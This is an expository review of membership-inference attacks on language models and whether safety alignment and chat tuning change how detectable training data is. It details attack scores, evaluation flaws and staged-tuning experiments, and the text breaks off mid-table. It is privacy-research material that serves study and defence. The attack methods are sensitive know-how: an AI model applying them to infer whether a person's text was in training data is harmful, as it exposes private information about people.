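# Does Safety Alignment Make Language Models More or Less Vulnerable to Membership Inference?

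## What membership inference tests and what safety alignment changes

A membership-inference attack (MIA) is a test that predicts, from a model's behavior, whether a given example was in its training data. Examples in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to a demonstration in genomics that an outsider could use a database's published statistics to tell whether it contained a particular genome. Membership alone can reveal private information. If everyone in a medical study has the same disease, knowing that a person took part reveals their diagnosis.

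Safety alignment is training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text. It teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as people prefer. Whether it makes the model more or less vulnerable to membership inference has no single answer, mostly because "the training data" can mean several things:

- the pre-training data, which is the large collection of web pages, code and papers that the model learned from first;
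- the demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers attached;
- the preference and safety data, which hold comparisons between answers, along with harmful requests and the refusals that should follow them.

Someone's old blog post is in the pre-training data, and a conversation in which a user told a chatbot about self-harm may end up in the safety data. Alignment could plausibly weaken the traces of the blog post, because it moves the model's weights away from where pre-training left them, while leaving new traces of the conversation. Measuring one of these effects reveals little about the other.

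### How a model becomes "aligned"

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts with the desired responses. Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, to train the model to favor responses like the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

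The last two steps overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons, then use it to score the language model's outputs, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the compared pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that developers go beyond demonstrations partly because safety, politeness and tone are hard to pin down as one "correct" response. The choice of method matters for privacy because DPO trains the language model directly on the text of each pair, whereas in RLHF the human comparisons reach it only through the reward model's scores.

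*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete training recipe, which few developers publish, for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers pre-trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material and a further 50 to 100 billion to help it handle long documents. To make the Instruct version, they used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The SFT mix drew on 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295, about 5%, came from the three datasets listed under safety. In the DPO mix, the safety share was 26,671 of 259,922, about 10%. Nearly everything else was chat, mathematics, code, science, tool use and similar material.

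Developers have good reason to mix safety examples with other data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, added short harmless requests to its training data because the safety examples otherwise paired short requests almost only with refusals. A model could learn from such data to refuse anything brief. But mixing makes it hard to isolate the effect of safety training on privacy. Comparing the Olmo 3 base model with the Instruct model mostly measures the effect of general assistant training. It also measures the effect of a round of reasoning training, since Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct SFT from a model that had already gone through SFT on worked-out reasoning.

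Not every further training stage makes the model safer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at successive stages and had another model judge the answers. On the SORRY-Bench test set, the base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% at the end of the Instruct pipeline. On AILuminate, the rates at the same three points were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO, which came between SFT and the final model, raised the rate. So if an attack weakened between the SFT checkpoint and the final one, added safety would be a poor explanation, because the model had become slightly less safe by these measures. A clean test of safety training's effect would train two models identically, except that one gets safety examples where the other gets the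 same number of harmless ones.

### The attack as a game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) states the standard definition of membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set from some source and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source that the model never trained on. The attacker may query the model and draw more data from the source, and has to guess whether the model trained on the example.

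Almost every attack computes a score for the example and guesses "member" if the score is above a threshold. A high threshold produces few false alarms but also misses most members. Attacks differ in the score they use.

**The loss.** For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is the average surprise of the model at each token, given the tokens before it:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

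Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest attack labels an example a member when its loss is low. But some text, such as a standard license notice, has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on that copy of it. Carlini and colleagues tested the loss attack on an image classifier that they had trained on half of a standard dataset. The attack was right 60% of the time overall and was good at identifying non-members, but it could not reliably identify members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time.

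**The ratio to a reference model.** The obvious repair is to ask whether the text is *unusually* easy for this model. The attacker takes a second model, the reference model, and computes

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

Both models have a low loss on the license notice, so the ratio stays near 1. A private email that only the target trained on should give a higher value. The test depends on the choice of reference model. For alignment data, the natural choice is the same model before tuning, but this is nearly useless for detecting pre-training data because both models were trained on it. Detecting pre-training data requires a reference model that learned from similar text but not from the text in question, and Wu and Cao list the difficulty of finding one among the method's main practical limits. A substitute that needs less compute replaces the reference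 model with an ordinary file compressor, zlib, and compares the loss with how much the text compresses.

**The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA)**, from Carlini and colleagues, compares the target's score on an example with the scores of models trained with and without that example. The attacker trains many models of the same design as the target, half with the example and half without it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's scores and checks under which curve the target's score is more likely. Suppose that models trained without a certain email have an average loss of 3.1 on it, and models trained with it average 2.7. A loss of 2.75 from the target then points to membership, although the same loss on a different email might not. An "offline" version needs less compute because the attacker trains only the models without the example, then checks whether the target's confidence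 is too high to fit in with theirs.

Running LiRA on language models takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to do it, the largest with about a billion parameters. They settled on 128 reference models per attack because doubling to 256 improved the result by only 0.2%. Attacking alignment data could take less compute, because an attacker could start every reference model from the same public base model and repeat only the alignment stages. The attacker would still need the developer's alignment recipe and data similar to the developer's.

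The scores therefore require different kinds of access. The loss requires the probability that the target assigns to each token of a text the attacker supplies. The ratio also requires a suitable reference model. LiRA requires the token probabilities, data from the same source and the ability to retrain. An attacker who sees only the text that a chatbot writes can compute none of these scores directly, and must instead prompt the model about the example or sample many outputs and look for telltale patterns. The usual labels for these situations are unreliable, so it is safer to ask what the attacker has. For example, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls access to token probabilities "grey-box", while Wu and Cao use the same term for an attacker who knows part of the training data.

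### How to read an attack's success rate

The most common summary of an attack's performance is the AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Values tend to be low on language models. Hayes and colleagues never reached 0.7 with LiRA on models they trained in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset matched to the model's size.

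Shi and colleagues found much the same using attacks that need less compute on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their benchmark covers pre-training data, the higher-quality "mid-training" data that follows, and post-training data from SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The zlib attack, the best of those that needed no labeled examples, averaged 0.68, with 0.59 on pre-training data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. Shi and colleagues attribute these differences to the type of text rather than the training stage. Curated math problems were much easier to detect than any other text they tested, and they appear in the later stages.

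The same benchmark shows that results depend heavily on the choice of non-members. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on wording, and on date and quality where they could. They checked that a classifier with no access to the model could not distinguish the two groups by their words (it scored 0.50). When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUROC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, which is more than any effect of alignment one could expect to measure. A comparison of safety prompts from one source with non-members from another may therefore reflect the difference in source.

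Hayes and colleagues also give two reasons to expect that alignment data could be more exposed than pre-training data, other things being equal. In a model with 140 million parameters, examples from late in training tended to be easier to detect than early ones, and alignment comes last. Repetition also made detection easier. With a 44-million-parameter model, two passes over half the data gave an AUROC of 0.744, against 0.620 for one pass over all of it. These were pre-training runs on web text with no alignment stage, so they support only a guess about aligned models.

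Average accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious breach for the users it identifies, while the second is worthless. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attack catches, at a fixed, low false-positive rate (FPR), where it wrongly flags only, say, 0.1% of non-members. By that measure, even LiRA caught only 1.4% of members in the one language model they tested, a small GPT-2 trained for 20 passes over its data.

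The attacks that need little compute may still be useful for comparing whole models. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that the AUROC of the plain loss attack predicted LiRA's TPR across five sizes of GPT-2, with a typical error of 0.018. This is encouraging for studies that lack the compute to run LiRA. However, it does not help identify which texts were members, and none of the five models was aligned.

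### Base rates

Even when an attack has a good TPR at a low FPR, how far an attacker can trust a positive result depends on the share of candidates that were members. If 1,000 of 100,000 texts are members, an attack with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 1% flags 50 members and 990 non-members. Only about 5% of the flagged texts are members, so an attacker who accuses a developer of having used any one of them will nearly always be wrong. Most papers test with equal numbers of members and non-members, and in that setting the same attack would be right about 83% of the time.

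Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, re-examined LiRA with this problem in mind and changed the evaluation in three ways. They trained the targets with the ordinary techniques that keep a model from overfitting, in some cases starting from a pre-trained model. They made the attacker set the threshold using the attacker's own models, whereas earlier evaluations had tuned it on the target. They also computed precision, the share of flagged examples that are members, for cases where members make up 50%, 10% or 1% of the candidates. The table gives their results for the full version of LiRA on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the threshold aimed at an FPR of 0.001%.

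| How Jebreel and Sánchez trained the target | Members caught | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA setup | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With measures against overfitting | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, from a pre-trained model | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

Results varied widely between target models, which the averages in the bottom rows don't show. At a looser FPR of 0.1%, precision with 1% members fell to 51% for the original setup and to 5% for the model that started from a pre-trained one. (In the second case, the TPR was about five times the FPR, as in the worked example above.) The set of flagged images also changed between runs. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the whole procedure twelve times, changing only the random seed, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 in all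 twelve runs. Its ranking of images from most to least exposed was more stable.

How much of this applies to aligned language models is an open question. Jebreel and Sánchez tested image classifiers and a model of shopping records, not language models, and they note that large generative systems may behave differently. The base-rate arithmetic still applies because it doesn't depend on the kind of model. The instability they found suggests that one training run and a handful of flagged examples are not enough to compare a model before and after alignment. The protective effect of starting from a pre-trained model would need a separate test for alignment. Alignment also starts from a pre-trained model, but its data differs from photographs in nearly every respect that might matter.

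### What a membership test leaves out

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general kind of leak. Stronger attacks try to recover part or all of a training example. In a membership test, the attacker already has the text and learns whether it was in the training data, while an extraction attack gets the model to produce text the attacker did not have. Extraction depends on memorization, which means that the model can closely reproduce a training example when prompted. This is a stronger condition than detectable membership.

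A membership inference attack can identify a document as training data even when the model is practically unable to recite it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly from its first 50 tokens. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would have needed over 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the correct continuation once.

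A chatbot disclosing personal details in conversation is also a different problem from membership inference. The details may come from a document the user pasted in or from a search tool, rather than from the training data. If they do come from training, safety alignment may well teach the model to decline the request, but a refusal only changes the chatbot's reply. An attacker with access to token probabilities doesn't need a reply, because they can supply the text themselves and check how probable it is under the model. A model can refuse every question about a person and still give that person's email a loss low enough to suggest it was in the training data.

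## Open models before and after chat tuning

The most direct way to look for an effect of alignment is to run the same attack on a base model and on the chat model made from it. *MIA-Tuner* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents a new attack, but it also makes this comparison for six pairs of open models. All seven existing attacks it tested had a lower average AUROC on the chat versions.

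The preprint *MIA-Tuner* (2024) used Wikipedia articles, so it covers pre-training data, with public text standing in for private text. The attacker could read the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens. The models, listed in an appendix, were Pythia, Falcon, LLaMA, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters and a chat or instruction-following version. The newest dates from February 2024.

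### Scoring the least likely tokens

One of the seven attacks uses only the model's loss on the text. Four others adjust that loss for how predictable the text is in general, using its compressed size, the loss on a lowercase copy, the loss on slightly altered copies, or the loss under a smaller model of the same family. The remaining two, Min-K% and Min-K%++, did best on the base models.

Min-K% starts from the idea that a text outside the training data is more likely to contain a few tokens that the model considers very improbable, such as an odd surname or an unexpected number. An average over the whole text hides them. The attacker therefore keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set $S_k$, and averages over those:

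$$\text{Min-K}(x)=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A higher score points to membership. Fu and colleagues used texts of 128 tokens, so with k at 20% the score depends on about 26 tokens. With k at 100% the score uses every token, which makes it equivalent to the loss attack.

Min-K%++ corrects for the fact that some positions are hard to predict whatever comes next. Suppose the model gives a surname a probability of 2%. If it spread its predictions evenly over a hundred surnames, 2% is high. If it put 95% on a different surname, 2% is low. The attacker replaces each log probability with a standardized value,

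$$z_i=\frac{\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

and averages the lowest k% of these. Here $\mu_i$ is the average log probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions at that position, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation. This takes more access than the loss attack, because the attacker needs the probability of every possible next token and not only the one that appears in the text.

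The table gives the average AUROCs that Fu and colleagues report. The last row is their own attack, which requires training on labeled examples.

| Attack | Base models | Aligned versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.641 | 0.612 | −0.029 |
| Loss against zlib size | 0.660 | 0.632 | −0.028 |
| Loss against a lowercase copy | 0.636 | 0.605 | −0.031 |
| Loss against altered copies | 0.625 | 0.602 | −0.023 |
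| Loss against a smaller model (two pairs only) | 0.651 | 0.557 | −0.094 |
| Min-K% | 0.675 | 0.633 | −0.042 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.775 | 0.596 | −0.179 |
| Fu and colleagues' tuned attack | 0.980 | 0.971 | −0.009 |

The aligned version had the lower score in all 38 comparisons, counting each existing attack on each pair separately. The size of the drop varied by attack. The margin over guessing shrank by about a fifth for the loss attack and by about two thirds for Min-K%++, which went from the best of the seven attacks to the second worst.

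Part of that last fall comes from the choice of k. The table uses 10% for Min-K%++, which was the best setting for the base models and the worst for the aligned ones. At 40%, the average is 0.762 for the base models and 0.621 for the aligned ones, according to the preprint's appendix. That fall of 0.141 is still much larger than the one for the loss attack.

### Forgetting as an explanation

Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose some of what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. They suggest that instruction tuning and RLHF weaken the traces of individual pre-training texts as well as general knowledge. Scores for members and non-members then overlap more, and every attack does worse.

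This idea is plausible, and it fits Hayes and colleagues' finding that early examples within a single pre-training run were harder to detect, which they too describe as forgetting. But Fu and colleagues don't test the idea separately. One test would be to check whether tuning raised the loss more on members than on otherwise similar non-members.

The results of their own attack also don't fit the explanation well. They trained a soft prompt, a short series of artificial input vectors placed before the text, on 80 members and 80 non-members. For an aligned model, they trained the soft prompt to make the model answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text was in its training data. For a base model, they trained it to widen the difference in loss between the two groups. The attack reached an average AUROC of 0.980 on the base models and 0.971 on the aligned ones.

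Prompting could not recover the traces if chat tuning had erased them, so tuning at most hid them from the simpler scores. Fu and colleagues write both that tuning "obliterates the memorization trails" and that their attack "reactivates the faded memorization signals", but only the second description fits a score of 0.971. The closeness of the two averages is weak evidence that the traces survived intact, because the averages come from different procedures, one based on a yes-or-no answer and the other on loss.

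The large fall in Min-K%++ could have another cause. The score depends on all of the model's predictions at each position, through $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. Chat tuning changes those predictions broadly, for instance by concentrating probability on fewer tokens. The preprint's appendix also states that each existing attack followed the same procedure on both kinds of model, which suggests that the chat models received article text without the conversational format they were trained on. Either the changed predictions or the missing format could make the standardized scores noisier without removing any trace of a particular article. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation either, so it is only a guess.

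### Members from before 2017, non-members from 2024

All of these numbers have a more serious problem. The developers of most of the six models did not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot look up which articles are members. Fu and colleagues followed the method of an existing benchmark, WikiMIA, which infers membership from the dates of events. Its members are Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which almost any web-trained model will have trained on. Its non-members are articles about events from 2023 or later, which a model trained before then cannot have seen. For newer models, Fu and colleagues built WikiMIA-24, with members from before 2017 and non-members about events after March 1, 2024. The table above uses this version.

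The labels are probably right in nearly every case, but the two groups differ in date as well as membership, since one covers the world before 2017 and the other covers 2024. A model that finished training in 2023 will usually predict an article about a 2016 marathon better than one about a 2024 election, even if neither was in its training data, because the people, teams and phrases of 2016 appear on thousands of other pages that were. An attack can therefore score well by detecting an article's date rather than its membership.

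Even simple methods can exploit this. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members of the original WikiMIA from non-members without using a language model. Their crudest rule extracts every date in the text and guesses "member" if the latest is before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++, the best attack reported on that dataset. A simple classifier that counts words identified 94.7%. Das and colleagues also tested seven other datasets, and on each one a method with no access to the model beat the best published attack.

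In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran the equivalent check on WikiMIA-24. They trained a small classifier on features of the text alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999. Fu and colleagues' tuned attack had reached at most 0.998 on any model. On a harder variant, WikiMIA-hard, the text-only classifier reached only 0.577 and the best published attack reached 0.640, so benchmarks of this kind need not be so easy to solve from the text alone.

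Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations provide no evidence about whether a model leaks its training data. That is a fair criticism of the evaluations, but the attacks may still detect more than dates. Some of Min-K%++'s score may reflect real membership, though the dataset gives no way to tell how much.

**The drop after tuning.** One could defend the comparison by pointing out that the articles are the same before and after tuning. Whatever advantage the dates give, the attacker has it both times, so the change should reflect membership alone. This would work if tuning left the model's response to dates untouched, and there is no reason to expect that. For the loss attack, the average difference between the two groups has two parts:

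$$\bar\ell_{\text{non-members}}-\bar\ell_{\text{members}} = \Delta_{\text{date and topic}}+\Delta_{\text{membership}}$$

The AUROC depends on this difference relative to how widely the scores spread within each group. It falls if the membership part shrinks, which is what forgetting means here. It also falls if the date part shrinks, perhaps because the chat data is more recent than most of the pre-training data and contains some newer vocabulary, or if tuning adds noise to the scores of both groups. The table does not show which of these happened. The membership part could even have grown, as long as the date part shrank by more.

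The objection is stronger for the near-perfect scores, because the tuned attack learns from labeled examples. It trains on 80 articles about events before 2017, marked "Yes", and 80 about events in 2024, marked "No", and the easiest rule to learn from these is to sort by date. An AUROC of 0.971 on chat models may only show that they can still distinguish old news from new. If so, the score doesn't count against forgetting or show that traces lie dormant in the weights. Hayes and colleagues raise a related concern that attacks that fine-tune the target model bring new data into the test, which makes it harder to say what the result shows about the original training data.

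A later test by Shi and colleagues supports this reading. They ran the tuned attack on OLMo 2 models with their matched members and non-members. The average AUROC was 0.55 when the labeled examples came from the same kind of text as the test examples, and 0.49 when they came from other kinds. In most of the tests with the same kind of text, the attack had fewer than 80 labeled members and 80 labeled non-members, which may have lowered its scores. But it had more than 80 of each in the tests with other kinds, and Fu and colleagues had reported an AUROC above 0.95 on Llama 2 with only 30 of each.

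### Attacks on pre-training data without the date gap

Researchers had already published doubts about such high scores by early 2024. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is the Pile, a public collection with a held-out test set, so the paper took members from the training set and non-members from the test set. With the 12-billion-parameter model and text from the whole Pile, the AUROC was 0.513 for the loss attack, 0.521 for Min-K%, and 0.558 for comparison with a reference model, which did best. Every attack stayed below 0.6 on every type of text except computer code.

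One reason they gave is that developers usually make only about one pass over an enormous dataset, which leaves little trace of any one document. The other is that non-members share a lot of wording with members. In the Pile's Wikipedia articles, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in an average non-member also appear somewhere in the training data.

Duan and colleagues then deliberately recreated the date gap. They kept Wikipedia members from before March 2020 and replaced the non-members with ones from August 2023 or later, which shared only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The table compares their results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia with those of Fu and colleagues for a model of the same size and family.

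| Wikipedia articles and model | Loss | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, same period, base model | 0.514 | 0.512 |
| Duan and colleagues, later non-members, base model | 0.675 | 0.714 |
| Fu and colleagues, later non-members, base model | 0.714 | 0.759 |
| Fu and colleagues, later non-members, chat version | 0.693 | 0.738 |

In the last two rows, chat tuning lowers each score by 0.021. In the first row, the attacks beat guessing by only 0.014 and 0.012. If the first row is a fair guide to how much membership signal these attacks pick up in Pythia, losing all of it would not account for the whole drop. The comparison is rough, since the articles and text lengths differ, and Duan and colleagues used a version of Pythia trained on data without duplicates, which makes detection somewhat harder. Still, it suggests that the date gap accounts for most of the drop, at least for these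 two attacks on this pair of models.

Results near 0.5 could mean that the models leak very little or that the attacks are too weak. Hayes and colleagues addressed this with LiRA, splitting one web dataset at random so that dates could not help the attack tell members from non-members. They found a real but uneven signal. After one pass over a dataset matched to the model's size, the AUROC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for 489 million and 0.553 for about a billion. Over ten passes, the AUROC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Weak attacks may therefore partly explain why Duan and colleagues' results were close to guessing. But even LiRA's results stayed far below the 0.971 and 0.980 that Fu and colleagues' tuned attack averaged on WikiMIA-24.

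Hayes and colleagues also found that the outcome for a single text depends heavily on chance. The probability that LiRA correctly identified a given member had an average standard deviation of 0.143 across target models and random seeds. This is a reason to be cautious about Fu and colleagues' smaller differences, which come from a single seed and have no error bars.

The latest results on pre-training data are similar. Shi and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models and report average scores of 0.56 for the loss attack, 0.57 for Min-K% and 0.51 for Min-K%++. They suspect that Min-K%++ loses part of the signal by standardizing each token, which would weaken it on any model. They did not run the same tests on the base models, so these results don't establish whether tuning changed how detectable the data was.

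Attacks on fine-tuning data have advanced much further. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents an attack that uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. It compares the probability of the correct token at those positions before and after fine-tuning, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. On a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

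The method uses the base model as its reference, so it does not help with pre-training data. It does show how different the two risks can be.

### What the word "aligned" covers

Even if the drop reflected a loss of membership signal, it would not be clear that safety training caused it. Fu and colleagues call a model aligned if its developers used instruction tuning or RLHF to make it respond to users, and their six aligned models were tuned in different ways. Meta trained Llama-2-chat on human preferences about safety as well as helpfulness. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Mistral AI released its Instruct model as a quick demonstration, with no moderation mechanisms.

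Llama-2-chat had the smallest drop on the loss attack, from 0.619 to 0.614, though one might expect it to have the largest if safety training were responsible. Mistral's model fell from 0.604 to 0.571, and Vicuna, which was tuned from LLaMA, fell from 0.681 to 0.654. Llama 2 also had the smallest drop on Min-K%, 0.008 compared with 0.048 for Mistral. All three fell a great deal on Min-K%++, Vicuna the most. Nothing in this pattern suggests that safety training, rather than chat tuning in general, caused the drops. But three models are far too few to show that safety training has no effect, particularly given the date gap.

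*SoK*, a review of membership inference on language models (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), recommends better designs that assign membership at random. Researchers can use the random training and test splits of open models, insert unique random sequences into the training data, or fine-tune on a random half of a small dataset. For models that are already released, one proposal is to compare documents from just before and just after the training cutoff. This comparison needs care because even documents from adjacent months can differ. In a dataset of scientific papers from February and March 2023, Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for one conference's submissions.

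Meeus and colleagues left models trained with reinforcement learning out of their review. Applied to the question of safety training, though, their advice suggests holding the following fixed:

- The base checkpoint. Its full training data should be public, so that nobody has to infer membership from dates.
- The texts. The same members and non-members should serve before and after tuning, drawn at random from the same sources and period, and a classifier that uses only the text should score about 0.5 on them.
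- The overlap with the tuning data. If an instruction dataset quotes a Wikipedia article, tuning may refresh the very trace that the test is meant to follow.
- The tuning itself, apart from safety. Besides getting harmless examples in place of the safety ones, the comparison model should match the aligned one in example length, training method, learning rate and number of steps. A third model, given the same amount of ordinary text instead, would show how much any further training lowers the scores.
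- The attack, including the value of k and the format of the input. Researchers should settle these on separate data, since the best k for a base model can be the worst for its chat version.
- The sources of chance. This means several tuning runs with different seeds.

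## The same training examples followed through successive tuning stages

A comparison between a base model and its chat version is hard to interpret when nobody outside the company knows what either was trained on. Three studies from October 2026 mostly avoid this problem by using models with public training data or by adding the test examples to the training data. They also provide evidence about what a lower attack score means for the data.

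Later training could lower the score by erasing the membership signal, leaving nothing in the weights to distinguish members from non-members, so no attack would work. It could instead mask the signal, so that the weights still encode the difference but the output probabilities no longer show it. An attacker who can inspect or retrain the model might then still succeed. A score can also be low because of dilution. If a model trains on two million examples, each one may leave so faint a trace that there is little to erase or mask.

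### Models with known members

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) reran the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe with some examples left out. They started from the 7-billion-parameter base model and used the public training data for each stage, including 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model generated eight answers to each prompt and was trained to favor those that scored above the average of the eight.

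For each stage, they set aside 1,000 examples as non-members, 250 from each of four tasks (math, coding, instruction following and general questions), and trained on the rest. The members are another 250 examples per task, taken from the training data. For reinforcement learning, they chose members only from prompts that had changed the model, because a prompt has no effect when all eight answers to it get the same score.

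Two checks suggest that the groups differ only in membership. The best of nine classifiers that used only the text averaged 0.52 or 0.53 at each stage. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned four models, each on a single task. Attacks on these models scored between 0.756 and 0.935 on the task used for training and between 0.473 and 0.516 on the others. The second check is more convincing because the attacks could separate a task's texts only in the model trained on that task.

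It is unclear which checkpoints the DPO and reinforcement-learning stages started from. The main text describes a continuous pipeline in which each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, but the appendix lists the Allen Institute's official Olmo 3 checkpoints as the starting points for these two stages. If the appendix is right, the DPO and reinforcement-learning models descend from a checkpoint trained on the full SFT dataset, including the examples used as SFT non-members. That would not affect the test of each stage's own data, but it would rule out following the SFT examples through the large models.

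Attacks on the large models detected only the SFT data to any useful degree. Min-K%++, the best attack overall, had an average AUROC of 0.655 on SFT data, 0.516 on DPO data and 0.502 on reinforcement-learning prompts. An attack designed for preference pairs averaged at most 0.525 on the DPO data. The overall Min-K%++ average of 0.558, which Zhang and colleagues emphasize, therefore understates the risk to SFT data. On general questions from the SFT stage, Min-K%++ reached 0.758 and identified 40% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

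These attacks require the whole example, including the answer, and access to token probabilities. Attacks that only compare several answers written by the model stayed near 0.5, even on SFT data.

The differences between stages do not measure fading, because each model was tested on the data it had seen most recently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the training objectives. SFT directly raises the probability of a particular answer. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer only relative to that of the rejected one, and reinforcement learning has no fixed answer to imitate.

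### SFT examples after DPO and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to see whether a membership signal fades. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 SFT examples for five passes, which makes the members easy to detect. They then applied DPO with 10,000 examples and reinforcement learning with another 10,000. After each stage, they ran Min-K%++ on the same 1,000 SFT members and 1,000 non-members.

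| Task | AUROC after SFT | After added DPO | After added RL | TPR at 5% FPR after SFT | After added DPO | After added RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.871 | 64.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Coding | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 48.0% | 45.6% | 43.6% |
| Instruction following | 0.817 | 0.808 | 0.803 | 56.0% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| General questions | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.878 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
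| Average | 0.857 | 0.849 | 0.844 | 59.8% | 58.5% | 58.0% |

The attack identified 598 of the 1,000 members after SFT and 580 after the final stage. Coding accounted for 11 of the 18 lost detections. The AUROC fell at every step on every task, so the decline is probably real, but the margin over guessing shrank by less than 4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that later stages weaken the signal but leave most of it detectable, which is clearly right for this model.

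Min-K%++ lost only 0.013 here, compared with 0.179 on the chat models in the previous section. The two results do not contradict each other, because the earlier tests used pre-training data and had the date gap.

Two features of the experiment may limit how well the result applies to a real chatbot. First, the model saw each member five times within a small dataset, which gave the members an unusually strong signal at the start. A fainter signal may not survive later tuning as well. Second, the later stages may have changed the model only slightly. In the full-size recipe, DPO and reinforcement learning used a learning rate of one millionth, against 80 millionths for SFT, so each update moved the weights much less. If the small run used similar rates, one would expect the SFT examples to stay detectable. Measuring how much those stages changed the small model's behavior would make the result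 easier to interpret.

The experiment also lacks a comparison model given the same amount of ordinary further training, so the small decline may not be specific to DPO or reinforcement learning. It covers only one attack and one sequence of training runs, so the fall of 0.005 after reinforcement learning is too small to interpret on its own.

### A larger SFT dataset

The amount of other data in the SFT stage had a far bigger effect than the later stages. Zhang and colleagues trained the base model on SFT sets of different sizes, always including the 1,000 members and keeping other settings fixed. In the table, the entropy attack classifies a text as a member when the model's predictions are confident throughout, whatever token comes next.

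| SFT examples | Loss | Min-K%++ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.789 | 0.857 | 0.922 |
| 50,000 | 0.786 | 0.872 | 0.929 |
| 100,000 | 0.772 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| 200,000 | 0.761 | 0.868 | 0.905 |
| 400,000 | 0.662 | 0.743 | 0.598 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.618 | 0.682 | 0.517 |

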